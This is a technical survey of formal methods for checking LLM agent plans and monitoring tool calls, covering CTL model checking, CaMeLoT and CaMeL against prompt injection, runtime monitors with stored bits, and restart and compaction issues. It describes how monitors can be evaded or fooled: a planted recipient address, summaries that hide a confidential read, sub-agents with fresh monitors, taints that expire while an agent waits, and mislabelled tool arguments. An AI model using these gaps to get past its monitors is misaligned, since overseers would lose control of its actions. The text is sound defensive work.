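A program can check AG EF *restored* by working outwards from the innermost part of the formula and marking the states where each part is true.

1. *restored* is true in states 0 and 3.
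2. For EF *restored*, the program starts from those two states and follows arrows backwards. State 2 leads to state 3, and state 1 leads to state 2, so both get the mark. State 4 leads only to itself and doesn't. The formula is true in states 0, 1, 2 and 3.
3. For AG EF *restored*, the program looks for states from which the agent can reach an unmarked state. It starts from state 4 and again follows arrows backwards, to states 2, 1 and 0. The whole formula is true only in state 3.

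The plan starts in state 0, where the formula is false, so the check fails. The path 0, 1, 2, 4 is a counterexample, which the planner can use to repair the plan. If the agent archived the account instead of deleting it, and could get from state 4 to state 3, step 2 would mark all five states and the plan would pass.

AF needs a stricter backward step, which marks a state only when all its successors are already marked. In this plan, EF *deleted* is true in state 2, but AF *deleted* is false there because the agent may go to state 3.

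Each operator takes one pass over the graph, and a pass needs to follow each arrow only once. For a formula of length |φ| and a graph with |*S*| states and |*R*| arrows, the cost is

$$O\big(|\varphi| \cdot (|S| + |R|)\big)$$

*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) gives an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of both the formula and the graph.

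The size of the graph makes checking difficult. Each state has to record every fact the formula uses, including facts about history such as *approved*. Twenty independent true-or-false facts allow about a million combinations at each step of the plan. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that had model-checked plans on the scale of long software tasks, which may take hundreds of actions.

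### CaMeLoT

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies CTL to plans that language models write. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, a privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan in restricted Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts data from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at every tool call.

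CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time while the plan is running. If a long plan ends by isolating a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeL detects the violation only at the last step. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first tool call.

CaMeLoT builds its model by parsing the Python code. Each tool call becomes a state. An "if" statement becomes a fork whose two branches later merge, and a loop becomes a choice between repeating and exiting. The model ignores the conditions, so either branch is always possible. It also records which tools the plan has already called, so that formulas can refer to earlier calls.

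Each variable has one of four levels of provenance: trusted, user, untrusted, or output of the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted level among them. If CaMeLoT can't tell from the code alone whether a value is trustworthy, it treats the value as tainted. A standard model checker, nuXmv, then tests the formulas. When one fails, CaMeLoT describes the counterexample to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the repair budget runs out.

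In one example, the plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages, and sends an email to that address. The state model of this plan has five states: a start, the three calls and an end. At the last call the recipient is tainted, because anybody who can post in the channel could have planted a false address. The plan therefore fails the check against a policy that requires a trusted recipient, before anything is sent.

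The policies cover four kinds of requirement, here with shortened names:

| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | AG(*remove_user* → *user_trusted*) | Remove a user only if the name comes from a trusted source |
| Taint | AG(*send_money* → ¬(*recipient_tainted* ∨ *amount_tainted*)) | No untrusted data in the recipient or amount of a payment |
| Order | AG(*host_from_qllm* → A[¬*isolate_host* U *confirm_host*]) | If the quarantined model supplied the computer's name, confirm the computer before isolating it |
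| Termination | AF *done* | The plan always finishes |

The last formula is hard to satisfy in a plan with loops. If the model always allows another round, one path repeats the loop forever and never reaches *done*. The checker therefore needs a fairness assumption, which here means assuming that loops end. The algorithm of Clarke and colleagues can accommodate this.

**Comparison with CaMeL.** Nikolaou and colleagues could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time. They then ran both systems on 97 tasks without any attacks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. They agreed on 59 of the other 75, passing 42 and blocking 17 even though there was no attack.

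Nine tasks passed only under CaMeLoT and seven only under CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to run-time facts that CaMeL uses, such as who may read a file. That explanation fits the nine tasks that passed only under CaMeLoT, but the other seven look more like the result of excessive tainting. Six of those seven came from the Workspace suite, where CaMeLoT's trust tags fully matched CaMeL's for only one of 14 tools.

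The second experiment used a plan for an agent that handles security alerts, seven CTL rules about whole plans, and seven variants of the plan that each broke one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that involved tainted data. This difference was expected because the rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that a model wrote when asked, for example, to skip the approval.

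The formulas themselves need checking. One rule says that a person must approve an isolation, but it checks only that the plan has called *request_ir_approval*. The plan given as the safe example makes this call and then isolates the computer without looking at the answer. If the reviewer refuses, the plan still passes unless the tool stops it.

Another rule, AF *isolate_host*, rejects any plan with a branch that closes a false alarm without isolating the computer. The rule that confirmation must precede isolation uses the strong form of "until", so it rejects a plan that never isolates or confirms anything. AG(*isolate_host* → *confirm_host_called*) would accept such a plan.

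**Rules from the user's request.** In the third experiment, a language model read the request and chose from ten kinds of obligation, such as "*b* only after *a*", which ordinary code turned into CTL. On the 97 AgentDojo tasks, it identified exactly the required state-changing tools 85 times. All 182 formulas were valid and used only known names. When the same model wrote CTL directly, 493 of 494 formulas were valid, so limiting it to the ten kinds gained little for this model. When GPT-4.1 nano wrote CTL directly, only 182 of 655 formulas were valid. For each of 20 further controlled cases, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a correct plan and a faulty one by hand. The extracted formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every faulty one, but this is weak evidence about plans that models write.

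CaMeLoT doesn't model who may read a value, and leaves confidentiality checks to CaMeL at run time. This limits its use for the running rule. If a plan gets a file's name from an earlier call, the code doesn't show whether the file is confidential. A cautious model would have to treat every such read as confidential, so it would reject some harmless plans.

### When the model is wrong

A model can include behaviours that can't really occur, or leave out some that can. The consequences depend on the quantifier. For claims about a simple proposition, with correct labels, they are:

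| Error in the model | "All futures" claim, such as AG ¬*leak* | "Some future" claim, such as EF *restored* |
|---|---|---|
| Too many behaviours | "True" is reliable, "false" may be wrong | "True" may be wrong |
| Too few behaviours | "True" may be wrong | "True" is reliable, "false" may be wrong |

CaMeLoT's model leaves out branch conditions, so it includes paths the program could never take. This is safe for its provenance and taint policies, because if no path in the model breaks a policy, no real path does either. However, CaMeLoT may reject a plan because of one of the extra paths.

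The same simplification is unsafe for "some future" claims. One AgentDojo request is to check recent transactions and change the password if something looks suspicious. CaMeLoT translates this into AG(*get_transactions* → EF *update_password*), which means that after the check the agent can still change the password. A plan could make the password change depend on a condition that is never true, such as the number of transactions being negative. CaMeLoT would still accept the plan, because its model treats that branch as one the agent can take.

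In that case the user merely has an old password. With the disabled account, the error can cause a false permit under the temporal rule. Suppose the plan disables the account and restores it only if a certain administrator agrees, and that administrator has left the company. Nobody can restore the account, but the model still contains a path back, so AG EF *restored* is true and the gate releases the action. Treating tools as black boxes has a similar effect, because a call to *restore_account* counts as a recovery even if the tool always returns an error.

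Simulation usually errs in the other direction. Zhan and colleagues run a household robot's task five times in a simulator, merge the runs into a tree and check CTL formulas on it, so "all futures" means only those in the sample. They acknowledge that this can miss violations and gives no formal guarantee. If one run in ten is unsafe, the probability that five independent runs are all safe is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

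AG EF *restored* combines both quantifiers, so either kind of error can make it come out true when it should be false. The model may include a recovery path that doesn't exist, or omit a state from which recovery is impossible. An engineer can rely on a "true" verdict only if the model includes every way things can go wrong and only recoveries that work. One practical approach is to add a recovery path only after somebody has tested it, and to model every call as one that can fail. Whoever relies on the verdict also has to trust the model, which also matters for guaranteeing the temporal rule.

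### When to check

The first check should come before the plan runs, when a rejected plan only needs to be rewritten. This check can also cover obligations that a gate can't enforce by refusing calls. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies branching plans with a theorem prover rather than CTL. One of its rules requires an agent that has written a file to read it back later, and the verifier can reject a plan if any successful path omits the read.

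A verified plan helps only as far as the agent follows it, and in He and colleagues' system the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it. On 50 airline tasks with verified plans assembled from reusable sub-plans, there were still 12 rule violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding a monitor that checked each call reduced the count to zero for both. This is the expected result for a working monitor, since it used the same rules that defined a violation. CaMeLoT has less of this problem because CaMeL's interpreter executes the same code that the model checker examined.

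A changed plan needs a new check that starts from the current history. Suppose the agent read a confidential file under the old plan, and the new plan begins with an external message. The new plan will pass if the model starts with an empty history, so the start state has to record that the agent has read the file and that nobody has given approval since. He and colleagues generate and verify a plan at every turn of a conversation, which makes their system more expensive than the alternatives they tested on conversational tasks.

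The gate should request another check just before an irreversible step, because facts in the model may be out of date. For example, a deleted database may be recoverable in the morning, when a backup exists, but not in the afternoon, if the backup is gone. Just before the deletion, the checker must use the backup's current status to test AX EF *restored*, which means that recovery is still possible from every state the deletion can lead to.

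## Computing verdicts and keeping state between actions

A monitor can check a temporal rule without rereading the whole trace before each call, even though the rule can depend on any earlier event in the session. For rules about past events, *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes how to compute each verdict from the new event and a few bits saved after the previous one.

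### One bit for the running rule

Suppose ¬*read* S *approve* is true at event *i* because of an approval at event *j*. If *j* is *i* itself, the new event is the approval. If *j* is earlier, the new event must not be a read, and the same approval had already made the formula true at event *i*−1. In general:

$$\pi,i \models \varphi\ \mathrm{S}\ \psi \iff \pi,i \models \psi\ \text{ or }\ \big(\pi,i \models \varphi\ \text{ and }\ i>0\ \text{ and }\ \pi,i-1 \models \varphi\ \mathrm{S}\ \psi\big)$$

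"Weak since" obeys the same equation except at event 0, where φ alone is enough because there is no earlier event. The monitor can therefore keep the value of ¬*read* WS *approve* in a single bit *s* and update it once per event:

$$s := \mathit{approve} \lor (\neg\mathit{read} \land s)$$

In a fresh session *s* starts as true. The gate refuses an external message if *s* is false after the update.

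| Event | Calculation | *s* afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | true | |
| *read* | false ∨ (false ∧ true) | false | |
| *send* | false ∨ (true ∧ false) | false | refused |
| *approve* | true ∨ (true ∧ false) | true | |
| *send* | false ∨ (true ∧ true) | true | allowed |
| *read* | false ∨ (false ∧ true) | false | |
| *send* | false ∨ (true ∧ false) | false | refused |

One bit is enough because two histories with the same *s* get the same verdicts on everything that follows. The monitor treats an agent that has read one confidential file since the last approval the same as one that has read a thousand. A refused message leaves *s* unchanged, so for this trace it doesn't matter whether the monitor records refused attempts. It does matter for other rules, as the next section explains.

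Anyone who copies the published equations should test them first. In Havelund and Roşu's list, the equation for "weak since" has the strong operator on its right-hand side. Implemented as written, it makes the formula false from the second event onwards in any session without an approval, so the gate would refuse messages from an agent that had read nothing confidential.

### Rules with several operators

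Havelund and Roşu's program generates monitoring code from any past-time formula. It numbers the subformulas, and at each event the generated code computes their values from the innermost to the outermost, using values from the previous event to evaluate temporal operators. The time per event is proportional to the length of the formula, and memory use doesn't grow with the trace.

The simplest version saves the previous value of every subformula, but only some of these values are needed to process the next event. One example in the paper has nine subformulas, and its monitor needs to save just three bits, one per temporal operator. In *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, Roşu gives an algorithm that needs only one bit per temporal operator for every past-time formula, and shows that no method can do much better in general. Suppose a rule has *k* separate triggers, each with its own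 condition on the past. Any trigger could come next, so the monitor must have stored whether each of the *k* conditions holds. Distinguishing the 2ᵏ possible combinations takes *k* bits.

For some rules, a monitor can store fewer values than the rule has operators. The definition of "weak since" contains two operators, H and S, but the monitor only needs to store *s*, because the new value of *s* depends only on its old value and the new event.

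The order of checking and updating matters. Take the single-use rule from the section on LTL, G(*send* → Y(¬*send* S *approve*)). The monitor keeps a bit *u* for ¬*send* S *approve*, which starts as false:

$$u := \mathit{approve} \lor (\neg\mathit{send} \land u)$$

Because of the Y, the gate has to check *u* before updating it. In the sequence *approve*, *send*, *send*, *u* is true when the gate checks the first message. The update then sets *u* to false, so the gate refuses the second. If the gate checked *u* after the update, as the running rule requires for *s*, it would refuse every message, because each message sets *u* to false.

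The logical operations take almost no time. Havelund and Roşu found that the slow part of their generated code was working out which propositions were true, and they rearranged the tests so that the code could skip some of them. Skipping tests matters more for agents, whose labeller may call a language model to decide whether a document is confidential. The update for *s* depends on *read* only if *s* is true and the event isn't an approval. In all other cases, the monitor can skip the model call unless another rule or the audit log needs the label.

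### Windows

Suppose an external message requires an approval within the last 6 steps and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's work) within the last 3. The monitor keeps a counter for each. The approval counter resets to 0 at an approval and otherwise rises by one per step until it stops at 7, which means "too old or never", so it has 8 possible values. The checkpoint counter works the same way but stops at 4, so it has 5 possible values. Together they have 8 × 5 = 40 states. Five bits can distinguish only 32 states, so the monitor needs 6 bits to store both counters.

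If the trace is *approve*, *lookup*, *lookup*, *checkpoint*, *lookup*, *lookup*, *send*, the counters are at 6 and 3 when the agent tries to send the message, and the gate allows it. One more lookup just before the send would bring the counters to 7 and 4, and the gate would refuse the message.

A counter tracks only the age of the latest approval, which is enough because if that approval is too old, all earlier ones are too. Writing the window out with repeated Y operators takes more memory because the monitor must store whether each recent event was an approval. For a window of 1,000 steps, that takes 1,000 bits instead of the counter's 10.

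Such windows need a consistent definition of a step. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single tool call often makes several facts true at once. If the system passes these facts to the monitor one at a time, each counts as a step, and an approval expires, with no error, after fewer calls than the operator intended.

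Clock-time windows need timestamps. Gunadi and Tiu (2013), in *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, built a monitor for Android phones, which record events in milliseconds and can produce thousands of them an hour. Storing them all was out of the question. They restricted windows to those that end at the present, such as "within the last ten minutes", and for each windowed operator they store one number, *m*, the length of the shortest window that would still make the formula true. For φ S ψ with a limit of *n* milliseconds, and Δ milliseconds since the previous event, the update is

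$$m := \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \psi \text{ holds now} \\ m + \Delta & \text{if } \varphi \text{ holds now},\ m > 0\ \text{and}\ m + \Delta \le n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the formula is true whenever *m* is above 0. With a ten-minute limit, *n* is 600,000. An approval sets *m* to 1. If the next event comes four minutes later, *m* becomes 240,001, and an event 599,999 milliseconds after the approval takes it to 600,000, the last value that counts. One millisecond later it drops to 0. The number fits in 20 bits however long the session lasts.

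A window that ends before the present is harder to monitor. Suppose a rule with a cooling-off period counts only approvals between one and ten minutes old. The latest approval may be too recent while an earlier one qualifies, so the monitor has to store several. An older method avoids timestamps by tracking a separate formula for every possible sub-window. Gunadi and Tiu calculate that two nested ten-second windows would produce about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ formulas. They put the storage at more than 30 GB, but one bit per formula would take roughly 300 terabytes.

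The paper's pseudocode contains an error that an engineer could easily copy. For "since" without a time limit, it looks up whether ψ held at the previous event, when it should look up whether φ S ψ held. With that error, an approval lasts for only one further event. If a rule records a read as "true S *read*", the monitor would falsely permit a send two events after the agent reads the file. The equations in the paper's text are correct.

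### Separate state for each file or recipient

The running rule has one bit for the whole session, so an approval that a manager gives after looking at a sales report also covers a salary list the agent happened to read earlier. A stricter rule requires an approval for each file:

$$\mathrm{G}\big(\mathit{send} \rightarrow \forall f\,(\neg\mathit{read}(f)\ \mathrm{WS}\ \mathit{approve}(f))\big)$$

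Every file now has its own bit, with the same update as before. The monitor can't store a bit for every file that might exist, so it lists only the files whose bit is false. Reading a confidential file puts it on the list, approving it takes it off, and the agent may send only when the list is empty. The list grows with the number of files awaiting approval. Ten thousand entries of 32 bytes take 320 kilobytes.

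The monitor can delete an entry whose value is the same as the default for a missing entry, because the deletion cannot change any later verdict. Here a missing entry means "clear", so the monitor can delete a file's entry once somebody has approved the file. It can delete a window's entry once the window has expired. If the monitor keeps separate state for each task, it can delete a task's entry when the task has finished, provided that the task's number is never reused and nothing the agent read during the task carries over to another.

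If a person approves each file for each recipient, the monitor needs a list of approved recipients for every confidential file the agent has read. A new read of the file empties its list. The storage for these lists depends on the number of approvals, which is usually far smaller than the number of possible pairs of files and recipients. The monitor can't delete a file's entry after an approval, because the file remains blocked for everyone else, so the state grows with the number of different confidential files read during the session.

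When memory runs out, a monitor can safely discard approvals and ask for them again later, but it can't safely discard its list of files the agent has read. If that list is full, the monitor can replace it with a single bit that blocks all external messages until somebody has reviewed the whole session.

**First-order metric monitoring.** MonPoly automates this bookkeeping, so engineers don't have to write it by hand for each rule. It is an engine for metric first-order temporal logic, the language with both time limits and variables. It receives a series of time points, each with a timestamp and a small database of facts, such as *read*(salaries) and *approve*(salaries). For each part of the formula, it computes a table of the values that make that part true. It evaluates "since" with the same recursion as for *s*, using tables in place of bits. It takes the table from the previous time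 point, removes the rows for which the left-hand side has failed or the time limit has passed, and adds the rows that newly satisfy the right-hand side.

The tables must be finite, which restricts how one can write a rule. The engine can't tabulate the files that the agent hasn't read, because that list is infinite, but it can tabulate the files that the agent has read and nobody has approved since. The rule then forbids a message whenever that table has a row, and the row shows the operator which file caused the refusal.

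Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly to monitor a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. One rule allows the release of a casualty's record to a partner only if somebody has authorised that release for that casualty and that partner within a time limit. MonPoly's verdicts matched those of their own monitor at every time point, which is good evidence that both programs evaluate the formulas correctly.

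Gunadi and Tiu handle variables more crudely. They replace "there is an app *x* such that" with a separate copy of the formula for each installed app, so 50 apps and three variables produce 125,000 copies. Their monitor took about 1 millisecond per event for their simplest rule and about 10 milliseconds for three more complex ones. They attribute the slowdown to the extra variable, but the simplest rule also didn't depend on history, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused it. The timings stayed level as the history grew, which supports their claim that the time per event doesn't depend on the history's length.

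Gunadi and Tiu note that no algorithm can monitor every first-order temporal rule with memory that is independent of the trace's length. An engineer who adds variables to a rule should therefore work out which events add entries to the monitor's memory and which remove them.

### Other ways to compute the same verdict

Stored bits work for past-time rules. Three other techniques also handle rules about the future, or let the operator decide later what matters about the past.

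**A precompiled automaton** for the running rule has two states, "clear" and "blocked", which correspond to the two values of *s*. A read moves it to "blocked", an approval moves it to "clear", and the gate refuses messages while it is in "blocked". A rule with *k* past operators can need up to 2ᵏ states, so ten operators may produce a table with 1,024 rows, while the ten update equations would fit on one page.

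Formulas that look forwards can need much more memory. *A Runtime Verification Framework for Access Control* (Nguyen, 2008) describes a tool that translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts or rejects infinite runs, then treats the automaton as a graph and tests whether it can still accept any run. A Büchi automaton may allow several next states for the same event, so a monitor has to track the set of states the automaton could be in. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and tracking sets of states can add a second exponential. Roşu cites results that monitoring full LTL as events arrive takes exponential memory. For a formula of length 5, a memory of 2⁵ = 32 bits already has more than four billion possible states. These are worst cases, and the forward-looking version of the running rule still needs only three states: "clear", "blocked" and "violated".

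Some engineers may prefer regular expressions because they are more familiar. Monitoring ordinary ones takes a manageable amount of memory, but Roşu proves that adding a "not" operator can make the required memory exceed any fixed tower of exponentials, even if the monitor reports violations late. His proof corrects an earlier paper he co-wrote, which claimed that exponential memory was enough.

**Formula progression.** A monitor can also rewrite the formula after each event, so that what remains is exactly what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use this method to monitor language models. The rewriting separates what has to hold now from what has to hold later. For the two operators in the forward-looking running rule:

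$$\mathrm{prg}(\mathrm{G}\varphi) = \mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \land \mathrm{G}\varphi, \qquad \mathrm{prg}(\varphi\ \mathrm{W}\ \psi) = \mathrm{prg}(\psi) \lor \big(\mathrm{prg}(\varphi) \land (\varphi\ \mathrm{W}\ \psi)\big)$$

A proposition becomes true or false according to the current event. Let *R* be the rule G(*read* → (¬*send* W *approve*)).

| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| (start) | *R* |
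| *read* | (¬*send* W *approve*) ∧ *R* |
| *lookup* | (¬*send* W *approve*) ∧ *R* |
| *approve* | *R* |
| *read* | (¬*send* W *approve*) ∧ *R* |
| *send* | false |

After a read action, a person can understand the remaining formula as "no message until an approval, and the rule continues to apply". Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to automata partly because they can put this readable formula into the model's prompt as a reminder. They can also see which of several rules failed, and add or remove rules without recompiling.

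A second read without an approval would produce another copy of ¬*send* W *approve*, so the formula grows with every read unless the program removes duplicates. Progression can also fail to detect a contradiction. For example, F *send* ∧ G ¬*send* can never be satisfied, but progression returns the same formula instead of "false" as long as the agent sends nothing.

After a violation the formula stays "false", so Alamdari and colleagues have a version that resets it and continues monitoring. In a gate, resetting to the original formula *R* would be dangerous. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file and then tries to send a message. If the gate refuses the message and restores *R*, the formula no longer reflects the read, so a second attempt to send the same message passes. The gate should instead restore the formula it had just before the refused attempt.

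**Rechecking the whole trace.** The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* keeps a trace of every tool call's inputs and output, along with relevant facts about the tools' data at the time. Before each call, it adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the specification into one logical formula. It then passes the formula to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. The call may go ahead only if the solver finds such values.

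The running rule doesn't need a solver, because on a complete trace a few lines of code can search backwards from the message until they find a read or an approval. A solver is more useful when the rule compares data from different calls. One specification in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* lets an agent open an order only after an earlier user lookup succeeded and returned the order's owner. With stored bits, an engineer would have to anticipate this comparison and save the right result.

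Thati and Rosu (2005) argue that a procedure that must store the entire trace isn't really monitoring. Storing the trace may be practical, since 10,000 calls at 5 kilobytes each take up 50 megabytes. But rechecking the whole trace after every call means processing about 50 million events in total, though solvers can reduce that number by reusing earlier work.

| Technique | Memory | Time per event | Ease of audit |
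|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | One bit for the running rule, at most one per past operator | One pass over the formula | Short equations, but the bit doesn't show which read caused a refusal |
| Automaton | One bit for the current state, plus the transition table | One lookup | Easy with two states, impractical with thousands |
| Progression | The remaining formula | One rewriting of that formula | The formula shows what is still required |
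| Whole trace and solver | Every event | Grows with the trace | All the evidence is available, but the auditor must trust the solver and the translation |

For the running rule, stored bits are the best choice for making the decision, but a separate log is useful alongside them. If the monitor saves the number of the event that last set *s* to false, it can look up that event in the log and name the file in the refusal message. The log also helps when an operator adds a rule mid-session, because new bits and new formulas contain no information about earlier events. If the operator adds the running rule at noon, a monitor that starts *s* as true will miss a confidential read from eleven o'clock, whereas replaying the log gives the correct value.

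### What to restore after a restart

Suppose the agent reads a confidential file, the monitor crashes, and the agent then attempts an external message.

| Event | *s* if the monitor restarts as true | *s* if it restarts as false |
|---|---|---|
| *read* | false | false |
| (restart) | true | false |
| *send* | true, allowed | false, refused |
| *approve* | true | true |
| *send* | true, allowed | true, allowed |

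If a monitor loses its state and restarts with the value for a fresh session, it has no record of the read and releases a message that the rule forbids. It must therefore restart with *s* false, which leads to one unnecessary approval if the agent had read nothing.

Havelund and Roşu chose different starting values. Their tool can attach to a program at any moment, and their "best guess" is that the program had always been in the state the tool first observes. That is reasonable for finding bugs, where a bad guess leads to a missed report or a false alarm. In a gate, the same guess would treat an agent whose first visible action is a lookup as never having read anything confidential.

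Setting all memory to zero isn't safe either. In Roşu's algorithm, every bit starts as false. If a monitor stores the running rule as two bits, "has read a confidential file" and "has an approval since the latest read", zeros mean no read has happened, and the gate allows the message. The monitor should treat any lost approval as absent and any lost taint (a record that the agent has touched something sensitive) as present.

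| Rule | Value to restore when the old one is lost |
|---|---|
| Approval within 6 steps | Counter at 7, too old |
| A grant lasts until someone revokes it | No grant |
| Each approval covers one message | Approval already used |
| At most three refunds | Three refunds already made |
| Separate approval for each file | Every file read and unapproved |

The last value would block the agent forever, because nobody can approve every file that exists. The operator needs another way to let work continue, such as having a person review the whole session or starting a new session that inherits nothing from the old one.

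Each of these rules has a most cautious state, which refuses every action that any other state would refuse, both now and after any further events. Other rules have no such state, such as the rule for the earlier tool that switches an outbound filter on and off, where the agent may send messages only after an even number of toggles. If the monitor loses the count, it cannot safely assume either "odd" or "even", because the state that refuses now will permit sending after the next toggle. The general method is to track every state the monitor might be in and allow an action only if all of them allow it. In this example, both states remain possible after every toggle, so the gate refuses all messages until an operator checks the filter.

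Saving the state to disk makes recovery less disruptive, but the monitor should save a taint before the gate releases the action that causes it. If the gate releases a read and crashes before the monitor has saved *s* as false, the monitor will reload the old value, true. If the taint is saved first, a crash before the release leaves a taint for a read that never took place, which leads only to an unnecessary approval. For the same reason, the monitor should mark a single-use approval as used before the message goes out.

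Restoring an old backup can be as harmful as having no backup. If an administrator restores this morning's copy of the monitor, *s* may still be true, as it was before the agent read the file. To detect this, the monitor can number its saved states and compare the restored state's number with the latest entry in the event log. If the log is complete, the monitor can replay the missing events. Otherwise, it should use the cautious value. Similarly, setting a clock back makes old approvals look recent, and a timer that restarts at each reboot can't measure the age of an approval granted before the reboot. The monitor should therefore treat time-limited approvals as expired unless it can establish their age.

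### Compaction, sub-agents and long sessions

Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions many harnesses replace the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called context compaction. The summary can omit every mention of the tool call that read a confidential file but keep facts from the file. A monitor that reconstructs the trace from the conversation would then find no read and allow the message. The state must therefore be stored outside the conversation, and compaction must not change *s*. A line in the summary such as "the manager approved" must not set *s* to true, because the model wrote the summary.

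The same reasoning applies to whether a session counts as fresh. If the agent keeps a notebook file between sessions and wrote in it while *s* was false, the notes may contain confidential material. The next session can begin with *s* true, but the monitor must treat opening the notebook as a confidential read.

Many agents also delegate work to sub-agents, each with its own conversation. Suppose the main agent reads a confidential file and asks a sub-agent to write to a partner company. If the sub-agent has its own monitor that starts with *s* true, that monitor allows the message, even though the main agent could not have sent it. The simplest solution is for the main agent and all its sub-agents to share one trace and one bit.

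With a single bit, a read by one helper blocks messages from all the others. If that stops too much work, the monitor can keep a bit for each agent and pass the taint along with every message, including results that a helper returns. When agent *a* sends text to agent *b*, the update is

$$s_b := s_b \land s_a$$

This works for a chain of any length, because each agent's bit reflects everything that reached that agent. Describing such a chain in one formula is harder. Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula of metric first-order temporal logic can express whether data can reach a forbidden computer through a network of arbitrary size. Gunadi and Tiu add recursive definitions to their language so that it can describe chains of calls between apps.

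Gunadi and Tiu also assume that two calls belong to the same chain only if they happen close together in time. They acknowledge that apps working together can defeat this assumption. A misled agent could also defeat it by accident, by working on something else before it sends the message. If a taint expires with time, the agent can evade it by waiting.

When helpers run at the same time, one helper's read and another's message can arrive together, and the monitor might check the message against the value of *s* from before the read. The monitor therefore has to finish checking one event and updating *s* before it starts on the next, even if the tools run in parallel.

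The stored bits take up the same space however long the session lasts. Counters must stop at their highest value, because one that wraps round to 0 would make an expired approval look new. Lists of files and recipients can keep growing for weeks if a session never ends. Operators can clear the lists by restarting the session every night, but this is safe only if they also clear the agent's conversation, notes and helpers.

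## Giving the monitor the right events

The monitor's bit *s* is only as reliable as its input labels. If the labeller misses a confidential read, *s* stays true and the gate releases the next external message, even if the formula and the monitor have no bugs.

### From a tool call to a label

Tools can describe the same action in different ways. Li and colleagues point out that a file read may arrive as a shell command, a call to a dedicated tool, or one field of a larger request. Their system turns each of these into a four-part event that records the action, its arguments by name, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of its output.

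Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, prepares events separately for each monitor. A projection selects the fields the monitor may receive, and an abstraction turns them into the monitor's input. For the running rule, the steps could look like this:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw call | *files.get*, path "/hr/salaries.xlsx" |
| Event | action "read file", file "/hr/salaries.xlsx", status "requested" |
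| After projection | action and file only |
| Labels | *read* true, *send* false, *approve* false |

*AgentLTL* (2026) skips the separate vocabulary and has rule writers use the tools' typed signatures directly. This removes one translation that could go wrong, but rule writers still have to name every tool that can send.

In Li and colleagues' policy language, a condition on an argument is false if the event doesn't have that argument. Suppose *send* means "the recipient is outside the company", and a new tool stores the address under "to" instead of "recipient". *Send* is then false for every message the tool sends, so the gate releases them all. When an argument is missing, a gate's labeller should return "unknown", and the gate should refuse the call.

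The running rule also depends on what is absent from the trace, because it allows a message when no confidential read has occurred. Li and colleagues note that such a verdict is sound only if the trace is complete. They assume it is, but acknowledge that it omits computation inside an opaque script. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* therefore includes the code that intercepts actions and tracks where data came from in the trusted computing base.

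### What the monitor must be able to distinguish

Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a monitor receives enough information. Let *H* be the set of histories that can occur in a deployment. For a history τ, let *b*(τ) be the correct answer, such as whether the agent may carry out the action it has just attempted. Let obs(τ) be the sequence of inputs that reaches the monitor. The condition is

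$$\forall \tau, \tau' \in H:\quad \mathrm{obs}(\tau) = \mathrm{obs}(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; b(\tau) = b(\tau')$$

If two histories give the monitor the same input, the rule must give the same answer on both. Ferrando proves that this holds exactly when some function $\hat b$ of the monitor's input gives the correct answer for every history τ in *H*, that is, $b(\tau) = \hat b(\mathrm{obs}(\tau))$.

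- **The condition is necessary.** Suppose $\hat b$ exists and two histories look the same. The function gets the same input for both, so it returns the same answer. That answer is correct for both histories, so their correct answers agree.
- **The condition is sufficient.** Suppose the condition holds. For each input sequence *w* that can reach the monitor, pick any history τ with obs(τ) = *w* and define $\hat b(w)$ as *b*(τ). All the histories that produce *w* have the same correct answer, so it doesn't matter which one we pick, and $\hat b$ is always correct.

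Suppose a monitor for the running rule receives tool names but not file names. It receives the same events for "read the lunch menu, then send" and "read the salary list, then send", but the rule allows only the first. No formula can distinguish the two from those events, so the gate has to refuse both messages or release both.

Whether the condition holds depends on *H*. If every file the agent can reach is confidential, tool names are enough, because no history contains a harmless read. If the agent can also reach a file that isn't confidential, a monitor that sees only tool names is no longer exact.

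The monitor doesn't need to receive everything. Ferrando notes that a trusted true-or-false fact can replace the credential that proves an approval. This keeps the credential out of the monitor, but the code that checked the credential must then be correct.

Discarding events can also break a rule that counts steps. Suppose an approval lasts for 6 steps and the trace is *approve*, seven lookups, *send*. The approval is 8 steps old, so the gate should refuse the message. If an engineer filters out lookups to save space, the approval appears to be one step old and the gate releases the message.

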